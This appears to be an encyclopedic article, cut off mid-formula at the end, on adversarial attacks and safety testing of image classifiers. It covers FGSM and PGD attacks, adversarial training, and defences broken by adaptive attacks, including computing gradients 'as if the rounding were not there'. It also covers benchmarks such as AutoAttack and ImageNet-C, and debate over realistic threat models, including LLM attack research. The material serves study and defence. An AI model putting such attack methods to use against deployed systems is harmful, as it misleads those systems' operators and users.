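# Adversarial robustness and safety testing of deep neural networks

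## What an attack asks of a network and what a safety test asks

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often millions, that are adjusted by training on examples. No programmer writes its rules, and nobody can check it by reading it line by line. People who want to rely on a network have to find out where it goes wrong by experiment or, sometimes, by mathematical proof. Researchers in *adversarial robustness*, which comes from computer security and machine learning, construct inputs to make a network fail. Researchers in *safety testing*, which comes from software and safety engineering, check whether a network's predictions hold across the range of inputs it will meet in use. Researchers in the two fields can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network and both be correct.

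The testing tradition is decades older than deep learning. The attacks date from around 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group both found that they could use a network's mathematics to search for inputs that fool it. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an accurate image classifier fail consistently. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write up that result.

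### What a classifier does

The standard case is the image classifier, which receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per class (cat, lorry, stop sign), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the prediction and $y$ is the correct label. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights over many labelled images to lower a *loss* $L(f(x),y)$, a number that is small when the correct class gets a high score and grows as the prediction gets worse.

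Developers measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. This gives a fair estimate of future accuracy as long as future images come independently from the same source. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks this assumption in two ways, by choosing unusual inputs and by sending one that works again and again. A network that errs on one input in a million will be wrong every time if an attacker finds that input and keeps sending it.

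### Three questions, three formulas

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately constructed to make a model give a wrong output. The definition covers more than ordinary images with invisible changes. Goodfellow includes a phone picture he took of an apple in a mesh bag, a strange setting that he sought out on purpose and that a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The definition also covers inputs that fail to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

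Before anyone can measure resistance to attack, they have to say which attack. Security researchers call this statement a *threat model*, and it sets out what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. A malware author, for instance, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for researchers who build defences, describe the usual restriction on the attacker's powers. The attacker starts from a natural input $x$ and may turn it into any $x'$ whose distance $D(x,x')$ stays within a *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$. Under the distance that researchers write as $\ell_\infty$, a common choice for images, no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack's question is then the size of

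$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the greatest loss among all permitted versions of one input, and the $\mathbb{E}$ in front averages this loss over ordinary inputs. The quantity therefore describes typical images under the worst permitted change. Researchers can rarely compute the maximum exactly, so they often report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack they have tried within the budget. A stronger attack could lower this share but not raise it.

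A safety test starts from the conditions of use, which engineers who work on automated vehicles call the *operational design domain*. In its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the British standards body BSI follows the driving-automation standard SAE J3016 and defines the term as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The University of York advises developers to show that the vehicle operates safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

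The domain settles which inputs matter. It leaves open how often each kind occurs, and for this engineers use an *operational profile*, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For a classifier the profile is a probability distribution $P$ over inputs, and the test's question is the size of

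$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y(x)\}\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the network's answer for $x$ differs from the correct label $y(x)$, and 0 when they match. The average is therefore the probability that the network is wrong on the next input it receives. (An engineer who thinks some mistakes are worse than others can replace the 1 with a weight that reflects severity.) The formula takes no maximum over inputs, so a fault that one input in a trillion triggers adds one trillionth to the total.

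*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set $S$:

$$\text{for every } x'\in S:\quad f(x')=y.$$

If $S$ contains everything within the attacker's budget around one image, such a proof means that no attack within the budget can change the answer for that image, and a successful adversarial example is a counterexample. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) treat attack and proof as a single problem, with the network as the system under verification, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification. They call robustness around one input *local* and robustness over a population of inputs *global*. The difference matters in practice because a proof for a thousand photographs does not cover the next one. $S$ can also be a physical range, such as every speed of an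 approaching aircraft between 0 and 500 miles per hour.

An average is also much easier to measure than a worst case. Carlini and colleagues note that averaging a few hundred or a few thousand samples is often enough to estimate it. No amount of sampling can establish the worst case, which is the main reason claims about resistance to attack are so hard to check.

### Test or verify, and on which inputs

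Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, classify ways of checking a system along two axes. The first is the method. An engineer can run the system on particular inputs and watch for faults, or produce an argument that it will not misbehave over a whole range of circumstances. The second is the choice of inputs, which can be naturally occurring or arbitrary, including any that an attacker sends.

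| | Naturally occurring inputs | Arbitrary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Accuracy on an ordinary test set | Accuracy on a test set after an attack has altered it |
| **Verification** | Guarantees from statistical learning theory, often too conservative for engineers to use | Proof that the prediction stays constant throughout a neighbourhood of an input |

They argue that testing with natural inputs is enough for traditional applications, but that a security guarantee requires proof covering arbitrary inputs. Testing gives only a lower bound on the number of failures. If a tester has found $n$ inputs on which the network fails, at least $n$ such inputs exist, but the engineer wants to know that there are at most $n$. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's more general statement that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

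A tester who collects failures wherever they turn up cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate, but one who draws inputs independently from the operational profile can, with a stated confidence. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures in a million independent draws would be less than one in 20,000, so a run with no failures is good evidence that the rate is lower. The bound holds only for that profile, and an attacker does not draw inputs from it.

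Goodfellow and Papernot depart from their own argument later in the same post. They present CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, and claim that a high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their earlier reasoning it cannot show this, since the next attacker may use a method that the library lacks. Both later co-wrote a guide with Carlini and others that contains the opposite advice, that standard attacks at default settings are not sufficient and an evaluator has to design attacks against the particular defence.

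Verification guarantees less than the second row of the table might suggest. The proofs that Goodfellow and Papernot discuss cover only a small neighbourhood of a chosen input, and nobody can list all the natural inputs around which the network should be stable. The neighbourhoods are small because people agree that every input inside them has the same true class, but the full region that shares that class may have a different shape.

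### What each tradition wants from a failure

In 2019, *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, by Pei, Wang and colleagues, drew on software testing to criticise both ordinary accuracy tests and attack research. Pei and colleagues objected that a randomly selected test set contains few or none of the rare situations in which accidents happen. They cited a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer, partly because the system failed to recognise the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. They also objected that attack methods are designed to find the easiest failures quickly. These methods add only minimal noise, whereas a car meets changes of light, and they stop when they find a failure, whereas a tester wants to find as many as possible. Pei and colleagues built tools to search for failures under realistic changes such as rotation, blur, fog and brightness, and others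 to prove that no such failures exist for a given input.

The complaint is fair if attacks are meant to imitate what happens on the road, but that is not one of the three reasons Carlini and colleagues give for studying robustness to attack. The first is that somebody may attack the system, although they note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, a common example in the literature. Another reason is to compare machines with people. Even where a network is more accurate than humans on ordinary images, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, which suggests that the network classifies images quite differently from people.

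The remaining reason applies even without an attacker, and it is the one that should interest safety engineers. Many environments contain randomness that is hard to predict. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so cannot distinguish the system from one that never fails. But if a capable adversary tries to break the system and cannot, chance is unlikely to break it either.

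A failed attack is evidence that a network is safe under random disturbance, provided that the disturbance stays within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$. Thick fog, for example, may change every pixel by far more than that. However, a successful attack is hardly any evidence that the network is in danger under random disturbance, and a small calculation shows why.

### One classifier, two verdicts

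A linear classifier, the simplest relative of a neural network, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. In this example, the classifier has 10,000 inputs and every weight is 0.01. The total for the image is 1, so the classifier answers "yes" with a margin of 1, and we assume "yes" is correct. The budget allows each input to change by up to 0.1.

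The attacker lowers every input by 0.1. Each change lowers the total by only $0.1\times0.01=0.001$, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 10, from 1 to −9. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that changing each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ can move the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The damage therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each one stays the same.

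Now let a tester change each input by 0.1 up or down according to the toss of a coin. The individual steps are exactly as large as the attacker's, but about half of them cancel the other half. The sum of 10,000 independent steps of $\pm0.001$ has a standard deviation of $0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, so the total typically lands somewhere near 0.9 or 1.1. To flip the answer it would have to fall by 1, ten standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability of this to

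$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\cdot 1^2}{10{,}000\times 0.002^2}\right)=e^{-50}\approx 2\times10^{-22},$$

where 0.002 is the distance between the two values that each step can take. A tester who tried a billion random patterns every second would wait more than 160,000 years, on average, for the first failure. The classifier passes any random test of this kind that anyone could run, and it fails the attack at the first attempt.

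Real classifiers behave similarly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a deeper network on images with added random noise, as a control for their experiments with training on attacked images. When the noise raised or lowered each pixel at random by a fixed amount, the network misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% without noise training. Noise that averages to zero mostly cancels out, so the network learns almost nothing from it about the direction an attacker will choose.

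Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two classes is flat, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest successful attack to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In the example $\sqrt{d}$ is 100, and the figures agree. An attacker can bring the total to zero by changing each input by 0.01, while coin-toss noise needs steps of about 1 to flip the answer at all often. The result also holds for nonlinear networks if their boundaries curve only slightly, and it fitted the deep networks on which they tested it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a ratio of the same order for a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes. Fawzi and colleagues also calculated that someone who can steer the noise within a randomly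 chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest attack.

The example also gives some support to Pei and colleagues. Independent coin tosses for each pixel are a poor model of the weather, because a cloud covering the sun darkens all the pixels together. For a classifier whose weights are all 0.01, a uniform darkening by 0.1 is exactly the change an attacker would make. A test with realistic changes of light would find in one step the failure that independent noise would not find in 160,000 years. This depends on the weights, since if half of them were −0.01, the effects of darkening would cancel, while an attacker who knew the signs could still move the total by 10. "Random testing" can therefore mean quite different things, and its results depend on which disturbances the tester thought of.

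Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) think, in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, that a failure is often not worth finding if nobody will ever run into it. They cite an old finding that users of some conventional software systems would have needed 5,000 years of ordinary operation to reveal about a third of the bugs. A tester with a limited budget who hunts such bugs hardly improves the reliability that users experience, and Zhao and colleagues argue that testing methods for neural networks waste effort in the same way when they ignore the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use. They would rather search for failures in the regions that users visit most. They leave malicious attackers out of their scope, reasoning that a probability distribution is a poor model of what an attacker will do. That seems right, and it limits their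 argument, because an attacker can search for a failure that users would almost never trigger by accident.

### Who decides what the correct answer is

All three formulas contain a correct label, which someone or something has to supply. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to 1978 and describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for the whole field. Where no full specification exists, a tester can sometimes build a partial oracle from known relationships between outputs. Otherwise, a person has to check the outputs.

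Writing a full specification for a neural network is often infeasible. Pei and colleagues observe that writing one for a self-driving car would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. They instead use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a slight change in lighting must not change the class the network assigns to an image. Several slightly different steering angles can all be safe, so the new angle must stay within a tolerance of the old one.

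Attack researchers rely on a rule of the same form, though they seldom call it an oracle. Having people label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers reuse the original image's label and choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that it should still be correct. In the linear example, this was the assumption that "yes" remains the correct answer after every input drops by 0.1. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist if the input lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's own boundary. If the true boundary were nearer, an attack that crossed both would change the correct answer along with the prediction, so the classifier would not be making a mistake.

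Attacks on standard benchmark images can change them enough that their original labels no longer fit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) included a small trial in which people looked at attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. For the remaining 10% or so, the label no longer fit the picture, and a benchmark that keeps the old label counts a network's sensible answer as an error.

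## Attacking an image classifier

Research on attacks has concentrated on one small task. The images come from CIFAR-10, whose test set holds 10,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in classes such as frog, horse and ship. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one of them by at most 8, a budget that researchers write as $\varepsilon=8/255$. In the usual threat model the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong class. (Security researchers call such an attacker *white-box*, and one who can only send inputs and look at the answers *black-box*.)

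The best ordinary networks classify 99.5% of the test photographs correctly when there is no attacker. The best network so far against an attacker still gets about a quarter of them wrong.

### Following the gradient

In the linear example above, the attacker could find the most damaging change directly from the weights. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ instead. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Developers already use the backpropagation algorithm to compute how the loss depends on the weights, and the same algorithm can compute how it depends on the input.

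If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$, a small change $\delta$ to the image has roughly this effect:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\approx L\big(f(x),y\big)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, and no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and uses the whole budget. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

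$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

A pixel that has little effect on the classification changes as much as one that has a large effect, because the budget limits each pixel separately and leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 255 are set to 255. The whole attack needs only one gradient computation. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 0.1 on the new scale, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

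The approximation behind FGSM is good only close to the original image. Further out, the loss curves and the gradient may point elsewhere, so a single long step can miss. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

1. The attacker starts from a random image within the budget around $x$.
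2. At the current image $x^t$ the attacker computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has moved more than 8 from its original to exactly 8 away.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and submits the result.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. In the paper's training runs, the attack took seven steps of size 2. These add up to 14, more than the budget, so the attack had some room to change direction.

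PGD climbs to the nearest peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks of almost the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that such attacks could miss isolated ones.

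### Training on attacked images

If developers can compute attacks, they can also train against them. *Adversarial training* looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For every batch of images, the developer approximates the maximum by running PGD against the current network, then works toward the minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to be rerun each time because changing the weights also changes which images fool the network. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, a small step against the weight gradient at the worst $x'$ lowers the maximum. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the worst $x'$ only approximately, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.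 With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as long as an ordinary one.

The training attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM images, which cut the error on FGSM-attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM images learns the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. The small networks they trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well.

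Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | A substitute network | 86.0% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
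| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and budget. An evaluator who had stopped after the substitute-network attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 86%.

### Why published defences kept failing

Finding the exact maximum in the formula is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Evaluators therefore depend on the attacks they try, and some have reported impossibly high accuracies. Mądry and colleagues point to a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure came from testing with FGSM alone. An attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn every photograph the same uniform grey, which makes it impossible for any classifier to tell them apart.

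Other evaluations failed less visibly, because the defence disabled the attack without removing the vulnerability. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so FGSM returns the original photograph and the measured accuracy is the same as without an attack. But if the pixel values are spread evenly between the multiples of 32, raising them all by 8 pushes a quarter of them over a rounding threshold. Each of those jumps by 32, so the average change that reaches the network is still 8. An attacker can exploit this simply by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

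Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named the phenomenon and showed how common it was. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) follows them in distinguishing three ways a defence can obfuscate the gradient. It can contain an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding. It can behave randomly, so that each gradient computation gives a different answer and the attacker has to average over many. Or it can feed the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which makes the gradient too small or too large to use.

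After this, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to try an *adaptive attack*, one designed for that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Many did, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen defences from the leading conferences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. People who propose a defence have usually stopped attacking it once they could no longer break it, so their failure to break it is weak evidence that it is robust.

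Some bad evaluations can be recognised without a new attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes "hardness inversion", in which a network appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the white-box attack succeeds less often, the evaluator has run it badly or the defence has obfuscated its gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs a comparison of this kind, among other checks, before the main attacks. An evaluation can pass such a check and still be bad.

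### A standard attack and a public table

By 2020 every group testing a defence chose its own attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps, so nobody could compare the results. Comparisons between attacks had the same problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that researchers showed each new attack beating earlier ones in a different set-up, with different settings and a different number of calls to the network.

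Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's *AutoAttack* (2020) removed these choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration and counts a photograph as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The attacks include improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and so works even where the gradient is useless. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy was nearly always lower than originally reported.

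*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, then applied AutoAttack to well over a hundred models under the same budgets. It excludes three kinds of defence that obfuscate gradients: networks whose gradient is generally zero, networks that behave at random, and networks that run an optimisation inside each prediction. Developers could tune their defences to withstand only this fixed attack, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks by third parties, particularly where AutoAttack's warnings suggest that it has overestimated robustness. The aim is to list the best known robust accuracy for each model. This is a sensible compromise with the finding of Tramèr and colleagues, since AutoAttack makes the figures comparable but only a person who studies the defence can find the weaknesses it misses.

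*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, classifies 93.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% without an attack. The 98 models in the 8/255 table average 87.49% without an attack and 53.44% under attack. Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from older or smaller designs rather than from adversarial training itself. Bunzel estimates the loss at 12.01 points against the best ordinary network, and at 7.59 points when each model is compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by about 21 points.

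Sources differ on which model leads the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. Both rankings would be right if an outside adaptive attack had lowered the best known accuracy for MeanSparse below 73.71%.

### How far more computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues built their model as part of a study of why such a simple problem remained unsolved after a decade. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial photographs that other networks had generated in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

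$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimated from the results (this $\alpha$ is not PGD's step size). The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ does not depend on the size of either, but it is lower when the artificial photographs are more realistic.

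According to the formula, the previous record holder, at 70.69%, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, and a larger run on 500 million images reached the 73.71%. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Training a network to match people, who also score about 90% on these images, would require roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

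The human figure comes from the trial mentioned earlier. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked photographs that the new network had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid because the label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid cases, the altered photograph clearly showed something else, and most of the people gave the same answer as the network. The average human score of 90.46% is based on the assumption that people would have classified the other 7,371 photographs correctly, and the attacks were not designed to fool people.

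The benchmark's invalid photographs do not appear to explain why the network scores below humans. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%, leaving the gap at about 17 points. The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human score is less impressive than it looks, because the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained, which all share one design, and the human score depends on three people.

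Progress since then fits the pessimistic forecast. MeanSparse uses the same network design as the 73.71% model and scores about 1.5 percentage points higher under AutoAttack. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 table, from July 2026, contains no model published after 2024. Newer work often improves smaller networks instead. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99% for a small adversarially trained network under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

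### Who would attack this way

The threat model behind this work may not describe any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to start from a given image and make a change that nobody could notice, and they did not find one. People who stream a boxing match illegally need to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. A spammer composes an image from scratch, and a malware author can rewrite the program in any way that leaves it working. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

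The budget also doesn't measure what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual distances. Gilmer and colleagues went outside the budget to attack the most robust network then available for handwritten digits, which Mądry's group had trained and nobody had broken within its budget. They drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle, leaving it perfectly readable. The network made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

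Evidence from practice supports this. In 2023 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, published *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack. For systems that detect intruders in computer networks, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons: outsiders cannot see the model's weights or query it freely, and the features it examines depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change them one by one like pixels. Lists of real-world cases exist, but *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics staged some of them without malice, and that it is unclear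 who else would want to carry them out. The absence of known cases does not prove that there are none, since a successful attacker has no reason to publish.

Defenders of the small budget reply that it was never meant to describe real attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call it a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness. An attacker who may change an image in any way can also change it by 8/255, so a network that fails under the small budget will also fail against that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that Goodfellow's group intended a toy problem of this kind and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. They object that it has not carried over, because the best defences optimise the benchmark figure directly.

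The reply is logically valid, but it proves less than its supporters want. It applies only to attackers who control individual pixels, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not. At 8/255 the condition is also not strictly necessary, because the attack makes about 7% of the photographs unrecognisable to people. The reply also concerns only a network that meets the condition fully. When no network does, a developer who raises robust accuracy from 60% to 70% by giving up ordinary accuracy may make the system easier to fool by other methods.

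A better argument for studying the toy problem is that researchers can tell whether they are solving it. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr and have some authority on broken defences, are mainly concerned with this. For an image classifier, the goal, the budget and the measure of success are all exact, gradient-based methods find stronger attacks than people do, and the network stays the same between tests. Research has since moved to large language models, where they think the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" text has no mathematical definition, almost any input is allowed, skilled people still find better attacks than algorithms do, and companies change their models without notice. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

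They also present the opposing view that the field looks worse only because researchers have finally turned to real security problems, and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They reply that models have improved against typical attacks but barely in the worst case. They propose that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or a well-defined scientific problem, and be judged accordingly. Work on pixel budgets belongs in the scientific group. By that standard, the criticism from Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to most of the mathematics, but it does undermine the many papers that justified the same budget on security grounds.

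### Robust accuracy and errors in ordinary use

A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that, for about three quarters of the test photographs, none of the four attacks found a change within the budget that made the network answer wrongly, so random noise within the budget is very unlikely to cause an error either. For the remaining quarter, either some change within the budget causes an error or the network misclassified the original photograph. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how often a user would encounter such changes, as the linear classifier showed.

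Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Adversarial training also helps against some natural disturbances, such as noise and blur, but it can reduce accuracy under others, such as fog.

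Robust networks make more errors than ordinary networks on unmodified photographs. Out of 10,000 test photographs, the best ordinary network gets about 50 wrong and the robust network MeanSparse about 640. Adversarial training therefore makes a network more vulnerable to what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until one is misclassified.

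Goodfellow, a co-author, stated in the paper that he disagreed with this part of the argument. He objected, as described earlier, that an ordinary test set leaves out attackers, who can find a rare error and use it repeatedly. He thought developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose the network accordingly. In one published comparison he cited, a robust model was worth using only if attacks within its threat model made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

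The current CIFAR-10 figures lead to nearly the same answer. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, and assume that the attack always succeeds against the ordinary network. The ordinary network then classifies a share $0.995(1-p)$ of all inputs correctly, and MeanSparse classifies $0.936(1-p)+0.7528p$ correctly. These shares are equal at $p\approx0.073$, so MeanSparse makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake caused by an attacker does a hundred times as much damage as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300.

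## ImageNet-C and tests under noise, blur and weather

Most classifiers will receive blurred or badly lit photographs far more often than attacks. A *common corruption* is a natural degradation of an image, such as noise, blur or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, the standard test for common corruptions, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

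### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Gaussian noise, for example, imitates the effect of low light, and motion blur imitates the effect of a fast-moving camera. The fog program draws a different cloud for each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training their networks on these 15 corruptions but allow training on others. They also provide four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

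The quantity of interest is an average over corruptions $c$ as well as over photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

The benchmark gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, so snow affects the score of an indoor camera as much as low light does. In principle, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world, which would make $C$ part of an operational profile.

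Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

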